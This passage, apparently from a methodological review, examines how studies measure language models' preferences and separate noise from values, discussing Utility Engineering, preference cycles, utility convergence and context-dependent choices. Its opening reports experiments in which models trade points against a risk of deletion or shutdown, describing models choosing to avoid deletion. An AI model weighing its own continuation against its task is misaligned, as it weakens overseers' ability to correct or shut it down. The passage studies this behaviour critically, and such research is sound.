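| Model | Switching point | Intensity steps between choosing 3 on 75% and 25% of occasions |
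|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 | less than 1 |

Claude's published effect size matches a step in which it always chose 3 up to intensity 4 and never from intensity 5 on. No finite slope fits such data best, and the switching point could lie anywhere between 4 and 5. Mikaelson's group thinks the model weighs the risk and avoids deletion once the probability of deletion reaches 50%. A fixed rule, such as "refuse at 5 or above", would produce the same step without finely weighing points against risk. Testing intensities between 4 and 5 would narrow down the switching point, and changing the number of points at stake would show whether it moves, as it should if the model weighs points against risk.

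At intensity 0, the control, choosing 3 had no unwelcome consequence. Yet the fitted curve for GPT-4o in the shutdown version implies that it chose 3 only about one time in ten at that level. The mention of shutdown seems to have affected its choices more than the intensity did, which makes its behavior closer to a bias than to a trade-off.

The group classifies only 5 of the 48 combinations as coherent preferences, but that count is probably too low. A combination qualified only if the share of choices moved in the same direction at every step of intensity. With 50 answers per step, a perfectly smooth curve with GPT-5's slope would fail this test about nine times in ten because of sampling error alone. Fitting a curve and testing whether the data depart from it would be fairer to models with wide spreads.

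A step from 4 to 5 on an intensity scale also may not mean the same for deletion as for computing power, a problem that dollar amounts avoid. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum after 1 to 60 months, and used logistic curves to find the future sum that each model valued as much as $1,000 now. Their main analysis used these indifference points to compare theories of how models discount the future, and left out models whose answers produced no consistent discount curve. Reporting the spreads of the logistic curves as well, including those for the excluded models, would have shown how finely each model distinguished the sums.

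## Why noise falls in larger models

*Utility Engineering* is the main source of the claim that larger language models choose less noisily. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 commercial models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. They had each model choose between the outcomes in 8,965 pairs, ten times in each order, and used the choices to fit an average utility and a variance for each of 500 outcomes. They then tested the fit on other randomly drawn pairs. Most of their graphs plot results against the model's MMLU score rather than its number of parameters, so "larger" in this study mostly means "more capable".

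They measured decisiveness by average confidence, the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair across both orders. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on a program that answers A or B at random.

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Probability of a cycle | 33% | 2.5% | −0.79 (logarithm) |
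| Held-out choices that the utilities predict | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

Random answers score above 50% on confidence because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. The more common side gets 58.8% of the tosses on average, so a model with 60% confidence is barely distinguishable from one that answers at random.

The group also trained linear probes, which predict an outcome's fitted utility from a weighted sum of the internal activity that its description produces in the model. The probes were close to chance for Llama 3.2 1B, but for Llama 3.3 70B they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted to the model's choices. The fitted utilities of different models also became more alike as MMLU scores rose, which the group calls utility convergence.

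The fitted utilities predict 92% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, which shows that its decisive choices also come close to forming a single order. If a model instead picked an answer at random for each pair and always repeated it, it would score 100% on confidence, but the fitted utilities would predict only about half of its held-out choices.

### An undocumented cycle count

The group writes that the probability of a cycle falls below 1% for the largest models, although it reports 2.5% for GPT-4o. It sampled triples from the pairs it had asked about and refers to an appendix for the details, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the preprint and limitations in the conference version. Neither version explains the calculation.

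There are two obvious ways to measure intransitivity. One is to take the majority answer for each pair and count the triples that form a cycle. The other is to multiply the choice probabilities, which gives the chance that three single answers form a cycle. The second figure is usually higher, because taking majorities removes many cycles that arise by chance.

The random baseline doesn't show which method the group used, because coin tosses should give 25% under either one, and the reported figure is 33%. Ties may explain the excess. Twenty tosses split evenly 18% of the time. If a triple also counts as a cycle when one pair is tied and the other two majorities point the same way around, the expected figure is 32%. This explanation is only a guess.

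The choice of pairs also affects the cycle count. The group's procedure favours pairs with similar utilities, which form more cycles than random pairs would. An optional final step fills in pairs the model was not asked about with predictions from the fitted utilities. Those predictions follow a ranking, so including them would lower the count. Autenrieth, who used the same utility model, specifies that he measured the share of cyclic triples among randomly sampled ones. A study should also state how it treats ties and which pairs were eligible.

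### How one change improves all three measures

Confidence, cycles and fit all come from the same answers, so a fall in noise improves them together. To see by how much, suppose the utilities of the outcomes follow a normal curve and each comparison adds independent normal noise. Let a be the standard deviation of the utility gap between two random outcomes, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Then:

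average confidence = 1/2 + arctan(a)/π

probability that three single answers form a cycle = 1/4 − (3/(2π)) · arcsin(a²/(2a² + 2))

GPT-4o's confidence of 90.3% corresponds to an *a* of about 3.2. In the table, those utilities stay fixed and only the noise changes. The last column shows the share of majority verdicts, each based on 20 answers, that the utilities would predict correctly if they were known exactly.

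| Noise relative to GPT-4o | Average confidence | Cycles among single answers | Best possible fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 95% | 0.7% | 99% |
| The same | 90% | 2.4% | 97% |
| Double | 82% | 7.5% | 94% |
| Four times | 71% | 16% | 89% |

A model with the same values as GPT-4o but four times the noise would appear to have less complete and less transitive preferences, and would look less like a utility maximiser. The three trends in *Utility Engineering* are therefore roughly one piece of evidence about noise. The choices also follow an order, which is a separate fact.

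For GPT-4o, the formula predicts 2.4% cycles from the confidence figure alone, close to the reported 2.5%. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the formula gives 25% for random answers where the group reports 33%. Still, a fixed ranking with noise could explain the reported cycle rate. GPT-4o's fit is 92%, below the possible 97%. Imprecise utilities could account for some of the gap, and choices that follow no single ranking could account for the rest.

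### The same preferences, less clearly expressed

Critics in online discussions of the paper suggested that values may not emerge as models get larger. In their view, a language model plays an assistant character whose preferences are much the same at every size, and small models answer the questions more noisily.

The measured preferences plausibly belong to a character the model plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for the default assistant and six other personas, including a slacker and an evil one, and each had a different pattern of preferences over 6,000 tasks. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B impersonate politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. But neither result shows that small models play the assistant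 with the same preferences as large ones.

A defender of the paper replied that the linear probe results refute the critics, because as models grow, utilities become easier to read from their internal activations as well as from their answers. The critics answered that probes improve with model size for almost everything. A larger model also has more layers, and the paper reports the result from the best one. The defender saw no reason why probes for values should improve faster than probes for facts. That may be right, but then the improvement is no longer evidence for emerging values over generally better representations.

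Another weakness of the probe evidence is that each probe is trained on utilities fitted to the same model's choices. If a small model's choices are too noisy to give good utilities, its probe learns from bad labels and scores poorly regardless of what the model represents. An experimenter could check this by training a probe on the 1B model's activations to predict the 70B model's utilities. Success would mean that the small model already encodes much of what the large model's preferences depend on. A second probe, for a neutral property such as an outcome's price, would show how much probe scores improve with model size in general.

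### Stronger preferences

If a larger model has stronger preferences among the outcomes, the gaps between its utilities are wider and the same noise reverses fewer choices. Choices alone can't show whether the gaps are wider or the noise is lower, so a test needs some quantity whose size is known independently of the choices.

Factual comparisons can serve as a control. The population gap between two cities is the same whichever model judges it, so a researcher can estimate how steeply each model's answers respond to it. Suppose a large model's answers respond three times as steeply as a small model's on city populations. If they also respond three times as steeply on preferences, a general gain in precision is enough to explain both results. If they respond six times as steeply, the extra factor of two may reflect stronger preferences.

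Chawla and colleagues already have suitable data, because their seven models judged cities and isotopes in the same format as jokes and moral dilemmas. They didn't estimate noise by model size, but the number of orderings they needed gives a hint. That number fell from about three for Qwen 2.5 14B to about one for the larger Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but stayed near three on the runaway-car dilemmas. The larger model seems more consistent about facts but not about the dilemmas. This is weak evidence, since the two models belong to different generations and one of the fits for the dilemmas did not converge properly.

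Another approach is to assign the values. An experimenter could tell models of several sizes that a client values a kayak at $500 and a horse at $800, and have them choose on the client's behalf. The instructions fix the gaps between values, so any remaining difference in noise comes from how well the models follow the instructions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that fine-tuning can also give an open-weight model a chosen tolerance for risk with high precision. But fine-tuning on choices trains decisiveness along with the values, so written instructions make a cleaner test.

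### Better understanding of the options

A model can't value an outcome consistently if it hasn't learned what the outcome involves. The list of 500 outcomes includes a 2% rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve and ownership of a popular domain name. A small model may have only a rough estimate of what a domain name is worth, and that estimate may change with the wording of the question.

If this explains the trend, noise should fall most for outcomes that take knowledge to evaluate and hardly at all for choices such as $10 or $500,000. Adding a short explanation of each outcome should help small models more than large ones. An experimenter can also ask factual questions about the same outcomes, such as whether a kayak or a horse would sell for more. If a model's answers about price are as inconsistent as its preferences, the noise probably comes from difficulty with the facts. *Incoherent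 Values?* (2026) includes graded series that vary one property of Mazeika's outcomes at a time, which could provide easy comparisons for these tests.

Some of Mazeika and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. They compared each model's utility for a gamble with the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The two were closer in models with higher MMLU scores, both when the prompt stated the probabilities and when the model had to infer them, as with the winner of a future election. The group interprets this as a move towards maximising expected utility, but it could equally reflect better arithmetic and better knowledge of politics, with no change in values.

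### Sharper output after post-training

Post-training uses example dialogues and ratings of answers to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. This can widen the gap between the logits of "A" and "B", which has the same effect on a one-letter answer as lowering the temperature. Developers might post-train their larger models more heavily, or the same training might widen the gap more in larger models. Every model on the group's list is a chat model, so its data can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

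Later training can change a model's decisiveness without changing its size. On the 0-to-100 scale of Nutter and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 84.8 before fine-tuning on invented documents and 41.6 afterwards, well below the 65.3 of an unmodified Qwen3-14B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored only 67.7 without any modification. Nutter's group suspects that this fine-tuning disrupts the post-training that made the models coherent. In support of this, Llama's score fell only to 73.3 when the group fine-tuned the base model and transferred the resulting change to the finished assistant.

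*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradict themselves when asked the same thing repeatedly. Adding more reasoning to the training answers did not fully restore their coherence. Mixing in innocuous data restored coherence in models trained on politically slanted economics answers. Both studies show that training can make a model noisier, but not that ordinary post-training is why noise falls in larger models.

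The direct test compares base and post-trained versions of the same model at several sizes. If post-training explains the fall in noise, noise should fall much less with size among the base models. But base models often respond unreliably to conversational prompts, which is why Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave priority to chat models. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt and reading the first token of the answer avoids some of this trouble, but the examples can strengthen a position effect, as they did for Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU.

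Temperature matching needs only the finished models. If a small model chooses the option it ranks higher 70% of the time and a large one does so 90% of the time, raising the large model's temperature from 1 to 2.6 brings it down to 70%. A researcher could choose the temperature at which the two models are equally decisive on factual questions and then compare their preferences. If the large model's preferences are still less noisy, sharper output in general can't explain the difference.

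Counting majority cycles is a check that needs no matching. Within one presentation order, neither sharpening of this kind nor lowering the temperature can remove a majority cycle. If larger models have fewer such cycles in exact first-token readings, something besides sharpness has changed.

### Fewer position effects and format errors

The group combines both orders before it calculates confidence, so a model that always answers "A" scores exactly 50%, lower than a coin flip would score. Llama 3.2 3B, which is on the group's list, may behave this way, since it always chose the first option in the pricing study described earlier. As models get larger and lose this kind of position bias, their measured confidence rises even if their answers within each order are no less random.

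Mazeika and colleagues write that order effects become rare in larger models, citing the rise in confidence as evidence. But confidence also rises when answers become less random while the options stay in the same order. Splitting the variance by order would show which of the two changed. A strong position effect can hide most of a model's sensitivity to content, so if that effect disappears, noise in the combined answers could appear to fall sharply.

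MMLU questions have lettered answers, as the preference prompts do, so a model with a strong habit of choosing one letter will score lower on MMLU and also give inconsistent preferences. Some of the correlation between MMLU scores and consistency may therefore come from the shared format. Plotting consistency against parameter counts, or against scores on a test with written answers, would reduce this problem.

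Unreadable replies have a similar effect if the software splits them evenly between the two options, because this moves choice probabilities towards one half. The share of unreadable replies at each model size is easy to report.

### Why utilities look more alike

Noise also affects the evidence for utility convergence. Random error in two lists of utilities lowers the correlation between them, so two pairs of models can agree equally well underneath and still show different correlations. Let a list's reliability be the share of its variance that comes from real differences between outcomes and not from error. Then:

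observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of list 1 × reliability of list 2)

In the group's design, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs and so in about 717 answers. For closely matched options with equal noise, the error variance of a fitted utility is then about 0.2% of the noise variance. The table shows the results expected for two equally noisy models if the true correlation between their utilities were always 0.8.

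| Average confidence with unlimited answers | Reliability of the utilities | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 55% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 71% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 90% | nearly 1 | 0.80 |

The observed correlation doubles from top to bottom even though the values are no more alike, but most of the rise comes between 52% and 55%. With this many answers, sampling error can explain why the noisiest models don't resemble any others, but it can't explain why models that are already fairly decisive converge.

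Errors that repeat are a bigger concern. A small model that misunderstands "a popular domain name" in the same way every time gets a precise but wrong utility for it, and more samples won't help. A researcher can include such errors in the reliability by describing each outcome in several ways, fitting utilities to each version and correlating the results. The researcher can then estimate the true correlation between two models by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. In the top row, 0.38 divided by 0.47 gives back 0.8, allowing for rounding. The group published correlations across wordings only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both fairly capable models, so its results don't allow this correction for less capable models, where it matters most.

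Shared beliefs could also produce convergence. The prompts describe observations about the world without saying what the world was like before, so, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, a model that believes cancer has already been cured would see little value in news of a cure. They found little such distortion, but they name convergence as the result that most needs checking. If larger models have more accurate and therefore more similar beliefs, their utilities can converge even if their values remain as different as before.

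### A test from discrete-choice research

Economists and marketing researchers have the same problem when they compare groups of consumers. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test that separates a difference in tastes from a difference in the ratio of tastes to noise. Applied to two language models and a list of n options, it works as follows:

1. Fit separate Bradley-Terry utilities to each model's choices.
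2. Fit both sets of choices again with one shared list of utilities, allowing a single multiplier for the second model.
3. Double the difference in log-likelihood and compare it with a chi-square distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A large value means that the two models' utilities are not proportional.
4. If they could be proportional, set the multiplier to 1 and test the loss of fit with one degree of freedom.

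In the earlier hand-fitted example, halving the noise doubled every fitted utility, so the test would show proportional utilities with a multiplier of 2. Preferences twice as strong would give the same result. But a single multiplier across several sizes would count against the idea that new values emerge as models grow.

With hundreds of thousands of answers, the third step will reject proportionality even when the differences are trivial, so a researcher should also report how well the shared utilities predict held-out choices. Each model also needs its own position term. Otherwise, a difference in position effects will look like a difference in values.

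The two Qwen3 models that chose between investments seem to have proportional values, since they differed mainly in how steeply they responded. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which tested them, concludes that a model's ordering of options stays fairly stable but the intensity of its preferences does not, and that this instability shows only when the model is nearly indifferent between options.

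### Comparisons across model sizes

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each prompt described a traveller and a departure airport and listed 300 possible destinations. The model wrote down a probability for each destination it considered likely, and the group repeated the request 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. For departures from Indianapolis, the destinations multiplied at different rates:

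| Llama model | Destinations in one reply | Different destinations in 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 29 | 100 |
| 70B | 19 | 32 |
| 405B | 30 | 54 |

The 8B model varied most from reply to reply, which fits the usual trend of noise falling with model size. But the 405B model named more destinations than the 70B one, and its list grew by a slightly larger proportion over the 20 replies. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on mode collapse, a loss of variety in generated text during fine-tuning, so differences in post-training may also matter.

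Greater repeatability did not make models of different sizes agree. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, ranged from 0.36 to 0.50 between model sizes, while changing the prompt for a single model moved it by 0.13 to 0.33. Any two sizes named the same top five destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, though this measure is strict because lists that share four of the five count as different. The disagreement also appeared in the Qwen and Mistral families, but was milder.

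This counts against the assumption that less noisy models must share the same preferences, but it doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*. The prompts ask where a described traveller would go, so the answers are predictions about someone else. The models also stated their probabilities in writing, and these may not match how often they would choose each option.

Takemoto covers a much wider range, with 75 model configurations from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters. Each judged 5,000 or 10,000 self-driving-car dilemmas that varied nine features, such as the age and number of the people at risk. For each feature, he calculated how much changing it alone changed the choice probability on average. He measured the distance between each model's nine numbers and those of people in the original Moral Machine experiment. This distance was proportional to model size raised to the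 power −0.10, so it was about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large. Size explained half of the variation. The trend held after he controlled for model family and release date, although the sizes of the commercial models are estimates.

Falling noise could produce this trend by itself, because random answers shrink all nine numbers towards zero. Suppose two features change people's choice probabilities by 0.50 and 0.30. A noisy model that weighs the features in the same proportion might have effects of 0.10 and 0.06, at a distance of 0.47 from people. A less noisy model might have effects of 0.40 and 0.24, at a distance of only 0.12, even though both models give the features the same relative importance. If noise kept falling until the model was more decisive than people, its effects would overshoot theirs and the distance would grow again.

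Takemoto also noticed that larger models cluster more tightly around the trend, though he judged this by eye. He suggests that larger models either converge on a shared moral profile or only become more consistent internally, and he leaves the question to future work. His data could help answer it. Noise that shrinks all nine numbers by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged, so a correlation or cosine similarity with the human numbers, corrected for sampling error, would show whether larger models give the features relative weights closer to people's.

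Models that reasoned at length before answering matched people's choices more closely, and the gain was greatest for small models. Reasoning might help a small model understand the dilemma, or it might weaken a position effect, as it did on MMLU. Measuring the position effect with and without reasoning at each model size would help distinguish these explanations.

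## Whether sharper choices are also stable

A language model's choices can become less noisy while its values become less stable. Its answers vary partly because of randomness within each context (a wording, a task or a stretch of preceding text) and partly because its indifference point moves from one context to the next. Pooling answers from many contexts shows only the total variation.

### Variation within and between contexts

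Suppose a model chooses between a kayak and various sums of money. In every context its choices follow a psychometric curve with spread s. The indifference point differs between contexts, following a normal curve with standard deviation τ on the logarithmic scale. The pooled choices then follow a curve of the same shape with a wider spread:

pooled spread² = s² + τ²

| | Small model | Large model |
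|---|---|---|
| Spread within a context (s) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation of the indifference point across contexts (τ) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pooled spread | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| Share of the pooled variance that comes from contexts | 4% | 80% |

The pooled spread falls by more than half from the small model to the large one, although the large model is twice as unstable. Suppose both models price the kayak at $500 on average. In a context one standard deviation below that average, the small model's price is $370 and the large model's is $274. One standard deviation above it, the prices are $675 and $911. Offered $500, the small model chooses the money 58% of the time in the first context and 42% in the second. The large model chooses it 98% of the time in the first and 2% in the second, so its choice is nearly certain within each context but reverses between them.

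A study that uses a single wording and task would report that noise had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level and would miss that τ had doubled. For one-letter answers in a fixed order, lowering the temperature shrinks s but not τ, so the pooled spread cannot fall below τ.

To estimate τ, a researcher can fit an indifference point in each context, take the variance of those estimates and subtract the variance due to sampling error, which is larger for a noisier model. With 100 answers per context at amounts near the indifference point, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.19 for the small model and 0.04 for the large one. Without the correction, the estimate of τ for the small model would be 0.35 instead of 0.30. Both s and τ are distances on a scale of log dollars, so researchers can compare them between models, unlike fitted utilities.

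### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on superficial features of the prompt. They changed labels and languages, put unrelated text before the question, and measured a model's utilities at several points in long logs of software engineering work. The utilities hardly changed. This is good evidence that the overall ranking of outcomes does not depend on such details, but an unrelated coding log contains little that should change a model's answers.

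Two sets of utilities can also be strongly correlated even when their exchange rates differ greatly. Suppose the utilities on a list have a standard deviation of 1.5, and each wording shifts the utility of every good by an independent random amount of about 0.1. The correlation between two wordings is then 0.996. If the utility of N units of a good is 0.2 ln N plus a constant, the same shifts typically multiply or divide the exchange rate between two goods by 2.7. The correlation stays high because the list includes both trivial and enormous outcomes, and small shifts cannot change their order.

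In an online discussion, a critic who reran the group's code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported changes of this kind. The original questions about lives name one group in each option, such as saving 600 Christians or 500 Muslims from terminal illness. The critic suspected that the models were comparing two pieces of news, without assuming that saving one group meant the other would die. When GPT-4o-mini had to choose between saving one person's life and receiving $30, with the money as option B, it gave the money a probability of 68%. Its explanation did not indicate that taking the money would let the person die. With the options reversed, it almost always chose to save the life.

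The critic then rewrote each option to state what happens to both groups. With this wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the life over the $30 more than 99.9% of the time in either order. In the full experiment, both models' preferences between religions and between nationalities became much weaker, though the exchange rates were still not exactly one to one.

Mazeika replied that his group deliberately wrote the prompts to ask about the state of the world that each piece of news implies. He argued that stating what happens to the other group describes a different state, so the utilities need not match. He added that the exchange rates had hardly changed when his group specified that the people "would otherwise die", and that in his own trials GPT-4o-mini nearly always chose the life over the $30. But he agreed that the models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason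 first brings the exchange rates much closer to one.

The critic answered that, on this interpretation, the exchange rates do not measure the value of a life. News that an American has been cured of malaria implies that there is malaria in the United States, so it could be worse news than a cure in Nigeria even to someone who values both lives equally. Mazeika responded that terminal illness exists everywhere, so mentioning it carries no such implication.

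Whoever is right, the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life applies to one wording of the question. If a model interprets the two wordings differently, the change between them is not evidence of unstable values, but the original rate measures something narrower than most readers would assume. If the model interprets them the same way, the change is a direct sign of instability. A researcher could help determine which is true by asking the model, after each choice, what happens to the people in the option it rejected.

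The same exchange revealed a possible source of variation unrelated to wording. The critic found that identical calls to GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave the money a probability of about 60% and sometimes gave the life about 90%, with the same figure tending to recur for a short time. Mazeika saw no such problem and reported nearly identical exchange rates across runs. If a provider's software behaves this way, answers from a single short session will agree with one another but still misstate the long-run probability. Spreading the repeats over several days would guard against this.

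### Changing the task around the question

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change of context. Five models made the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no task. The prompt named the task in a line before the options and, in a line after them, instructed the model to carry it out and choose. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The two experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

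In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has the better "vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. The group tested whether each pair of contexts produced different choices on each question, for a total of 60 tests per model. The number of significant results ranged from 15 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 37% of tests were significant across all five models.

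The task matters more than the exact wording. Paraphrasing the lines that set the context for Llama 3.3 70B produced significant results in only 3 of 30 tests. Changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, close to the 5% expected from false positives alone, whereas changing the task did so in 22 of 60. Paraphrasing moved a country by 0.36 places on average, while changing the task moved it by 1.03 places on the four questions without a factual answer.

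A shift of the same size is easier to detect in a less noisy model, so the counts of 15 and 33 do not by themselves show that the more capable model is less stable. Suppose that changing the context raises the price of a kayak by 35% in two models, one with a spread of 1.5 and the other with a spread of 0.3. A researcher asks each model 100 times in each context, offering an amount midway between the two prices. The noisier model takes the money 54% of the time in one context and 46% in the other, while the less noisy model takes it 69% and 31% of the time. The difference would be significant in about one study in five for the noisier model and in practically every study for the less noisy one.

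Similarly, when the group stopped Llama 3.3 70B from reasoning before it answered, the number of significant tests rose from 22 to 41, but the shifts became smaller. Compared with the question alone, the video script moved the countries of the Global South up two places relative to those of the Global North when the model reasoned, but only one place when it didn't. Without reasoning, the model also chose the same option in both presentation orders more often, in 88% of cases instead of 82%. The group suggests that these sharper answers made the shifts easier to detect.

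The standard form of the test is also a weak measure of stability because shifts in opposite directions cancel. It adds up, over all 105 pairs of countries, how much more often the first-listed country wins in one context than in the other, so the result depends partly on which country the analyst lists first in each pair. The sizes of the shifts are therefore a better guide than the number of significant results, and the second experiment provides several.

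For that experiment, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes, mostly adapted from Mazeika's list, and asked about all 1,225 pairs in every context, ten times in each order. They fitted a separate Thurstone model to the answers from each context.

| Model | Significant shifts in an outcome's rank | Average shift in rank, out of 50 | Median change in the ratio of two utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69-fold |
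| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68-fold |

Outcomes moved about as far on average in Claude's rankings as in those of Llama 3.1 8B, but nearly three times as many of Claude's shifts were significant. Sampling error also moves outcomes, and it moves them further in a noisier model. Some of Llama 3.1 8B's average shift of 2.7 places is probably noise, so its real shifts may be smaller than Claude's.

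The last column of the table seems to show more directly that Claude is less stable. For each pair of outcomes, the group divided one fitted utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median change, averaged over the models, was 2.47-fold. The group calls these ratios exchange rates, but they differ from Mazeika's, which compare the amounts of two goods that have equal utility.

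The ratio of two utilities depends on where the scale has its zero, which here is the outcome "no change from the current state". If two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, their ratio is 3. If a context makes "no change" more attractive by half a unit and alters nothing else, the utilities become 2.5 and 0.5, and the ratio becomes 5. Such shifts do occur. For example, Mistral ranked "no change" much lower when it was writing a Reddit post.

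Chance also contributes, because the largest of five estimates always exceeds the smallest. If each ratio were off by about 20%, the median change would be 1.6-fold even if context had no effect. Very decisive choices may add to the problem, because they show the order of a model's utilities but give a poor estimate of the gaps between them. Claude's figure may therefore be high partly because its answers are so decisive.

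Rankings avoid this difficulty. The correlation between rankings from different contexts averaged 0.96, because every context ranks a cure for Alzheimer's disease far above nuclear war. But among the 14 outcomes about human life, the average correlation for the least similar pair of contexts was 0.71. These outcomes differ only in region and in whether the benefit is one death averted or one healthy year of life, so many may be nearly tied, and small shifts can reorder them.

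Some changes in ranking between contexts would matter if they carried over to decisions. When Claude wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

It is unclear whose preferences these are. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose the option a Reddit user would defend, as a ghostwriter would. In those posts, Claude ranked owing money and a housing crash higher, which might only be because they make better posts. The group does not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. It would help to ask the model, outside the task, which outcome it would choose itself. It would also help to keep the writer's role the same and change only what the model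 has recently read.

According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's pairwise preferences shift substantially depending on who asks and how. The test covered one family of models and a narrow scenario about AI welfare.

### Making one option gradually better

Another way to test stability is to improve one outcome in small steps and check that a model chooses it at least as often after each step. *Incoherent Values?* took outcomes from Mazeika's list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. It then used GPT-5.5 to discard any series whose order was unclear, which left 100 "value ladders" of seven steps.

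Each model chose between every ladder step and each of 30 fixed comparison outcomes, ten times in each order at temperature 0. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each made of seven win rates. A curve passes if it never falls as the ladder outcome improves. An average of 59.5% of curves passed across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The table shows the six models tested under both reasoning settings, along with the share of curves that had a statistically significant upward trend.

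| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning | Upward trend without reasoning | Upward trend with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

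The researchers conclude that even the most capable models have substantially incoherent values, that coherence does not grow with capability, and that reasoning helps. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, with a pass rate of 60.0%, narrowly beat GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But the pass rate is a poor measure of coherence, because noise lowers it and saturation raises it.

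Suppose a model's true win rates on the three middle steps of a ladder are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the other four steps are certain losses or wins. With 20 independent answers per step, the observed win rate would drop from one step to the next at least once 41% of the time, even though the true rate never drops. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this sampling noise, but some commercial models still answer identical calls differently. Temperature 0 also lets a tiny difference between two logits decide the answer, so an incidental word in one step can change a win rate from 1 to 0.5 or 0.

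The base version of GLM-4.5, which has had no post-training, shows how harsh the rule can be. The researchers scored it from its output probabilities, and only 10.1% of its curves passed. Yet 87.4% had a significant upward trend, and rising or falling curves fitted its win rates about as well as they fitted any other model's. The low pass rate is most likely due to tiny reversals, which fine-grained probabilities reveal but 20 answers would often hide.

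Saturation has the opposite effect. If the comparison outcome is far better or far worse than every step of the ladder, the win rate stays at 0 or 1 and the curve passes without testing anything. With reasoning, 80.1% of Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A model that answered "A" to every question would also get a perfect score, because its win rate would be 0.5 at every step.

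This complicates the apparent benefit of reasoning. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the pass rate and lowered the share of curves with an upward trend, which is what we would expect if more curves had become flat. In GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered both.

The researchers argue that noise cannot explain the failures because it would affect all subjects equally. In the models without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. But noise reverses close choices far more often than lopsided ones. Outcomes that affect whole species may beat or lose to most alternatives at every step, which would protect their curves from noise. The amount of evidence also varies by subject, with 29 ladders about American politics and only one about religion.

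The researchers also point out that models recognise the better of two steps on the same ladder with 91% to 99% accuracy, so the models did not misunderstand the order. But noise that depends on the pair would produce the same pattern, as in the example of the bicycle and its bell. A model with one fixed ranking could recognise the better step and still produce uneven curves when the steps are compared with quite different outcomes.

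A fall in the curve violates strong stochastic transitivity whenever the model prefers the better step in a direct choice. It is a cycle only if the win rate crosses one half, because the model then prefers the better step to the worse one, the worse one to the comparison outcome, and the comparison outcome to the better step. The pass rate counts both kinds of fall equally. The researchers define measures that would separate them, including the share of falls larger than sampling error, and publishing the results from these measures would make the study more informative. The ladders show that current models respond to improvements in the right direction and often unevenly, but they do not establish which models have the more stable values.

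### Asking for prices

The form of the question can matter as much as its setting. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for amounts of money in two ways. Each prompt described a person, such as a traveller who mainly wants a cheap flight. Some questions asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Others presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two offers.

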